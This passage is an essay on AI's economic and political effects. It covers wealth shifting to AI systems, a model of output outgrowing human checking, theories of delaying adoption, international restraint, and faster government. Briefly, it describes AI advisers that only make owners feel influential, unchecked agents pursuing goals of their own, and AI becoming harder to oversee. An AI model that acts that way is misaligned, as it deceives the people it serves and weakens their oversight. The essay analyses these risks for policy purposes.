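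If growth continues long enough, people can lose most of their share of wealth even if they lose only a little at a time. Suppose people own everything at first, and each time the economy doubles, a tenth of the new wealth from their investments ends up under the control of AI systems, which keep all of their own gains. People's share of total wealth then shrinks by 5% with each doubling and drops below half after 14 doublings. That takes nearly five centuries at 2% annual growth, but only 14 years if the economy doubles every year.

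The wealth the aristocrats lost went to other people, however. Today the law does not let an AI system own property, so money that one investor fails to capture usually goes to another. Millidge's comparison is good evidence that a particular group of owners can lose its position, but much weaker evidence that people as a whole would. For that to happen, governments would have to let AI systems own assets, or owners would have to lose control of their companies in practice.

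The second possibility is more troubling because it needs no change in the law. Christiano imagines investors who legally own highly profitable companies but depend on AI advisers that only make them feel influential. Small shareholders already know little about what happens inside the companies they own, but they can usually rely on large investors, journalists and courts to notice the worst abuses. It is uncertain whether those groups could still do this in an economy run mostly by machines.

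### Would governments share the income?

Even if people collectively kept all the capital, most own very little of it, so they would need a share of the income through taxes and public payments. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem to politics, because people would depend on the state for their income when it no longer relied on their taxes.

Carvalho thinks the owners of AI might block redistribution altogether. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and power partly because they feared riots and strikes and partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. AI could remove both reasons, since machines don't strike and governments can use AI to suppress unrest. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after protests, and that the systems helped prevent further protests.

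He also describes how concentrated wealth could become political power. Companies that controlled the leading models could pay for lobbying and political campaigns, or threaten to cut off a country that relied on them. At the extreme, a rich family could convert its car factory to make robots, which would grow its food and run its household. The family would make no sales and pay no wages, so a government would have little to tax.

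Carvalho presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. If capable AI is cheap enough for small organisations to run, he expects power to be less concentrated, though companies that sell popular AI applications could still dominate their markets. He seems to weaken his own argument when he writes that rich countries can neither afford nor dismantle their welfare states.

Retired people are the best evidence against him. They do little paid work and cannot stop production by striking, yet rich democracies give them some of their largest payments, which politicians rarely dare to cut. Their votes clearly matter, but they also benefit from a widespread feeling that they have earned their pensions, and from the support of younger workers who hope to receive one later. A generation that had never worked might get less sympathy. Votes would probably protect people for a long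 time if elections stayed fair, but would offer hardly any protection otherwise.

### When output outgrows people's ability to check it

Money gives people influence only if they can tell whether they got what they paid for. In a model by Catalini and colleagues, the cost of doing a task with AI falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result falls slowly because checking takes an experienced person's time. Firms that do not have to pay for hidden faults then have good reason to use unchecked work.

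They call the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while people lose control and get less and less of what they need. In slightly simplified notation, an additional AI agent contributes

*v* × *s* − (1 − τ)(1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the share of AI work that people can check, and *v* is what an agent's output would add if people could check all of it. τ measures how closely the agents' goals match what people want, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The second part of the formula is the waste caused by unchecked agents that pursue other goals. If the result is negative, each additional agent uses up more than it adds.

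Suppose *v* is 1 and a lawyer can check 20 contracts a day.

| Contracts AI writes per day | Share the lawyer can check | τ needed to avoid a net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.98 |

The more AI produces, the more closely its goals have to match people's. In the model, checking AI's work also gets harder over time. Automation removes the junior jobs in which lawyers learn to spot mistakes, and when senior lawyers correct the AI's work, their corrections become training data for the AI that replaces them. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI could do the checking instead, because similar AI systems tend to miss the same errors.

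The formula probably exaggerates the danger, because it leaves out the value of good work that nobody has checked. The lawyer could also check 20 of the 1,000 contracts at random. If a tenth of the 1,000 had an obvious fault, the sample would include at least one faulty contract 88% of the time, and the firm could then stop and investigate. Some work is even easier to check. For example, an ordinary computer program can check a formal mathematical proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

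Checking a sample of contracts does not help with faults that the lawyer cannot recognise. A clause may look fine and fail in court eight years later, after the AI may have put it in millions of contracts. The model does not estimate how much of the economy's work can have faults this hard to spot, which is an empirical question. Nobody has measured what share of AI's work people can check today, so nobody knows how close any industry is to the point where more AI makes people worse off.

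## Can a society slow the change or make its institutions faster?

Regulators who wait to learn what a technology will do may find it too late to change anything. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that by the time the need for change is obvious, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust to the technology, and those who benefit from it resist controls. For example, a city that has spread into suburbs cannot easily give up cars. Collingridge advised favoring technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse.

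Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the dilemma to AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks detailed laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing AI in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to show how powerful ones might go wrong. He wants to slow down now because people can learn this from current models. On this view, the value of waiting depends on what people can learn in the meantime.

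### What a delay is worth

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this choice. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. After a disaster, some industries cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

A simplified version has two years and two industries, translation and power grids. A new AI system would earn each industry 10 a year. It has a 20% chance of proving harmful at the start of the second year, and half of the firms using it could not then stop. If a whole industry were stuck with the harmful system, the loss would be 20 in translation and 150 in power grids.

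| | Expected gain if the industry adopts at once | Expected gain if it waits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10 + 8 − 2 = 16 | 8 |
| Power grids | 10 + 8 − 15 = 3 | 8 |

Waiting a year gives up the first year's gain, which is 10 in both industries. It also avoids, on average, a tenth of the possible loss, because there is a 20% chance of harm and half of firms would be stuck. Waiting is therefore better only where the possible loss exceeds 100. Translators should start now, and power companies should start a year later if no harm has appeared. With many industries, adoption spreads gradually from the safest to the most dangerous.

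If the system becomes twice as powerful in the second year, doubling both its benefits and its potential harm, waiting still means giving up 10 but avoids twice as much expected harm. Waiting is therefore better whenever the original loss figure exceeds 50. Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same surprising conclusion that a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if the possible damage is larger than the benefits. If the damage is small, the opposite holds.

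Firms tend to adopt too early because they do not bear all of the harm. A power company that expected to pay for only 50 of the 150 in harm would value adopting at once at 13, and would go ahead. A tax of 10 on first-year use would be enough to stop it from adopting at once. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that regulators may not know enough to set a separate tax for each industry. They suggest a cruder alternative, a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk industries adopt freely and the rest must wait until a set date.

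Their numerical illustration assumes a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average and cause damages of one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. These figures are not much use as advice, because the probability is double the median answer in a survey about existential risk and the damages are assumptions. The model also works only if the technology grows more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, here 4% a year, so it cannot describe an economy growing by 30% a year.

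The model also assumes that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, and this assumption matters even more. If they could learn only by using it, they would learn nothing from a year of waiting. A trial in a tenth of the power grids would then be worth 7.5 in the example (1 + 8 − 1.5), nearly as much as waiting is worth when people can learn without using the technology.

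*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways of learning. It finds that regulators' best protection against the worst case is to cap how much a technology may expand in each period and revise the cap as evidence comes in. The cap still works when a firm knows more than the regulator, because a firm that chooses to go slower probably has bad news about the technology, and its caution helps everyone. The result assumes that regulators can measure the expansion and enforce the cap.

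Critics of delay argue that it harms people too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation. The loss also compounds, so if an economy would otherwise double every year, a one-year delay halves what people have at every later date until growth slows. In the example, if the system were worth 20 a year to power companies instead of 10, they should adopt it at once despite the danger. The American government has leaned towards the critics. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it has opposed state rules for the most advanced AI because it fears overregulation.

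### "Someone would say yes"

Even a worthwhile delay may be impossible unless rivals join in. Binder argues that if one American state bans robots, factories will move to a neighboring state. If the United States holds back and China does not, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. If both hold back, they still have to stop every other country, and Binder writes that the temptation would remain and some country would give in. A two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

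The history of the ribbon loom fits this argument. In the seventeenth century it let one worker weave many ribbons at once, and guilds persuaded governments across Europe to forbid or restrict it. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it in 1685. But a merchant had already brought one from the Netherlands to Basel, which lay outside the emperor's control, and the city became a leading producer of silk ribbon. A later emperor repeated the ban in 1719, presumably because people were ignoring it.

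Voluntary restraint in AI has fared no better. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* found no discernible pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

Some agreements to restrain an industry have also held. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the refrigerator and spray-can gases that destroy the ozone layer. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a country could not profit by staying out and selling to members. Manufacturers also had substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries had ended nearly all production by 2010. When factories in eastern China secretly made more, scientists detected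 the gas in the atmosphere, and emissions fell again.

The European Union has even held back from genetically modified crops on its own. Its farmers grow hardly any, while American farmers use them for almost all their maize and soya. European farms gave up some yield but survived, with help from subsidies. An economy can tolerate a rival with a modest, steady advantage. Binder's case is much harder, because if two economies start at the same size and one doubles every year while the other doesn't grow, the first is 32 times as large after five years.

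American voters tried to restrain data centres through local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

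These votes show that communities will turn down a rich industry, but the United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and a developer needs only one that agrees. If many more places refuse, good sites will become scarce and construction will slow somewhat. A town that keeps out a data centre avoids the noise and the water use, but its residents' jobs are no safer, because the town still gets AI from data centres elsewhere. Amodei sees the hostility mainly as an outlet for wider economic anxieties. He has an interest in that reading, and the local complaints are real, but if he is partly right, many people voted on data centres because nobody had asked them about their wider economic concerns.

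The competition objection is weaker against slowing down than against stopping. Binder himself expects regulation to slow deployment, and Polanyi thought that slowing a change could be worthwhile even if nobody could prevent it. Amodei wants only an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities. A country could probably delay that long without falling behind if it started far enough ahead, or if its main rival slowed down too.

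### What each kind of measure needs

| Measure | What it needs | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on deployment | Officials who can test AI systems and block them | Too few testers, vague definitions |
| Rules that start at a set threshold | A prompt measurement that firms cannot easily manipulate | Legislators cancel the rule when it starts to hurt |
| Income support that expands by itself | Records of people's earnings, and enough revenue | Rules designed for short recessions |
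| Agreements between countries | A way to detect cheating and a cost for staying out | Hidden development, home-made chips |

Limits on AI in the United States are so far mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed going further with a law requiring testing, outside evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejects a complete pause because he thinks it would deny people great benefits and could let authoritarian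 states build the most powerful AI first.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on a plan from the company that is winning. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise states that no single laboratory should decide the pace. A law would settle who decides, but people would still have to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which a government body would have to test models before release but could not block them, and companies could release a model if the body missed a deadline. If the body could test ten models a year and companies released forty, thirty would be released untested. Defining a law's terms also takes time. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber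 incidents, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents it covers.

Setting thresholds for action in advance saves time because the debate happens before the emergency, as with circuit breakers in share trading. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends preparing measures now and activating them as evidence appears, including limits on how far AI's abilities may advance in a given period. Progress would have to be measured often. Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work under only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. At a steady growth rate, the share would have passed a 10% threshold after about three and a half months, so an annual survey could have missed the whole increase. Anthropic also produced these figures itself, and a company that expected a threshold to slow it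 down would have reason to choose a method that gave a lower number.

Legislators can also switch off an automatic rule. A 1997 American law required cuts to the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, paid doctors whenever spending exceeded a target. Congress let one cut take effect, then postponed the next ones 17 times and repealed the rule in 2015. A threshold that halted a profitable AI system would face at least as much pressure to be suspended.

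In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) prefer to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate later. This is a reasonable answer to Collingridge because it keeps options open without giving up much now. But someone still has to decide when the need for regulation has become clear, and a threshold at least forces that decision.

For workers, Amodei suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs and, if job losses prove large and permanent, long-term income support. Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when someone moves to a lower-paid job, but gives nothing to people who find no job. Once enacted, it could expand without a new vote. A scheme that covers half the loss would pay $750 a month to someone whose monthly pay fell from $5,000 to $3,500. Paying that to eight million Americans, about 5% of workers, would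 cost $72 billion a year, or about 1% of federal spending.

The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically. Under the basic rule, a state qualifies only if its rate of insured unemployment is at least 5% and at least 20% higher than its average over the previous two years. If that rate jumped from 4% to 6% and stayed there, the extension would end once the two-year average had risen enough, even though just as many people were out of work. For lasting job losses, the rule should depend only on the level of unemployment, and payments would have to last longer.

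Agreements between countries address Binder's objection most directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's AI regulation, and a treaty under which countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The import ban resembles the trade rule that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, and it is plausible because few companies can make such chips. But a country that learned to make its own could ignore the treaty, and better software reduces the number of chips needed for a given ability. Secret AI research is also harder to detect than ozone-depleting chemicals, which scientists can measure in the atmosphere.

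Governments have only begun to cooperate. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent misunderstandings but does not restrict either country. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. These tools do not yet exist in a form that rivals would trust.

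### Using AI to govern faster

Governments could also try to keep up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the past century's events happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. They propose building AI tools for forecasting, bargaining and advice now, and removing rules that needlessly stop officials from using them.

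AI might reduce parts of the policy lag. It could check payroll records every day and warn of falling employment in an occupation months before a survey did. In treaty negotiations, it could compare thousands of versions and find one that both sides preferred to no deal, but it could not make either side trust the other's inspectors.

Rule-making may be where institutions can save the most time. A major American regulation usually involves up to 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment, up to 90 more days of review, and 60 days before it takes effect, or up to 300 days in total. An agency that did all of its own work instantly could finish in about ten months, whereas new workplace safety standards have taken nearly eight years. At 30% annual growth, the economy would expand by about a quarter in ten months and eightfold in eight years.

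No agency will get close to that limit soon. The Government Accountability Office found that changing priorities and the courts' strict requirements for evidence also delayed safety standards, and AI cannot set a new administration's priorities. If a chemical takes ten years to make people ill, faster analysis won't produce the evidence much sooner. In *We need a Department of AI*, Orynbayev (2026) recommends a more traditional remedy, a new department with enough civil servants to follow the industry closely and draft rules faster.

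AI can also overload the procedures it speeds up. In 2017 an American regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A language model can now make each fake comment different. An agency could use AI to sort the comments, but it would still have to work out which came from real people.

Officials who rely on AI may also come to depend on the companies they regulate, and may approve recommendations they do not understand. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee. It recommends giving citizens and the branches of government their own AI tools to check how officials use AI. It also warns that a government with the power to slow AI research could use it against every company except a favoured one. This risk is a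 strong reason to keep courts and legislatures involved, even though they take time.

### Delays that serve a purpose

Some delays are just time spent waiting in a queue. If a form waits three weeks for a clerk, nobody learns or decides anything in those weeks, so software can remove the delay with little loss. Delays in translation, searches of old rules, routine inspections and benefit payments are similar, provided that people can appeal to a human official when the software gets something wrong.

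Other delays give people time to find out what is happening and object. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration's outside advisers met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings. With around 2,000 Americans dying of Covid each day, a few days' notice would have been enough. But with no notice, only insiders could have prepared, and people who distrusted the vaccine would have had another reason to distrust it.

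Haste also causes problems in lawmaking and other government decisions. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later used one section to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised this. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, thought that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

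Elections are the hardest institution to speed up. At 30% growth, an economy nearly triples during a four-year presidential term, so voters would judge a government on conditions that had largely disappeared. More frequent elections would help only if people had time to follow the issues. AI could predict how people would vote, probably quite well, but they would not have consented to the result. People also change their minds when they argue with each other, and if predictions replaced elections, voters could not remove a government for acting on wrong ones.

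Legislatures can partly avoid this problem by debating emergency powers before they are needed. They can debate a power for a year, limit it to specified conditions, and make it expire after 90 days unless they vote to renew it. An official could then use it within hours because the legislature would already have consented. This approach suits both income support and limits on dangerous AI systems, but it runs into Collingridge's dilemma again, because a legislature can consent in advance only to measures against dangers that someone has foreseen.
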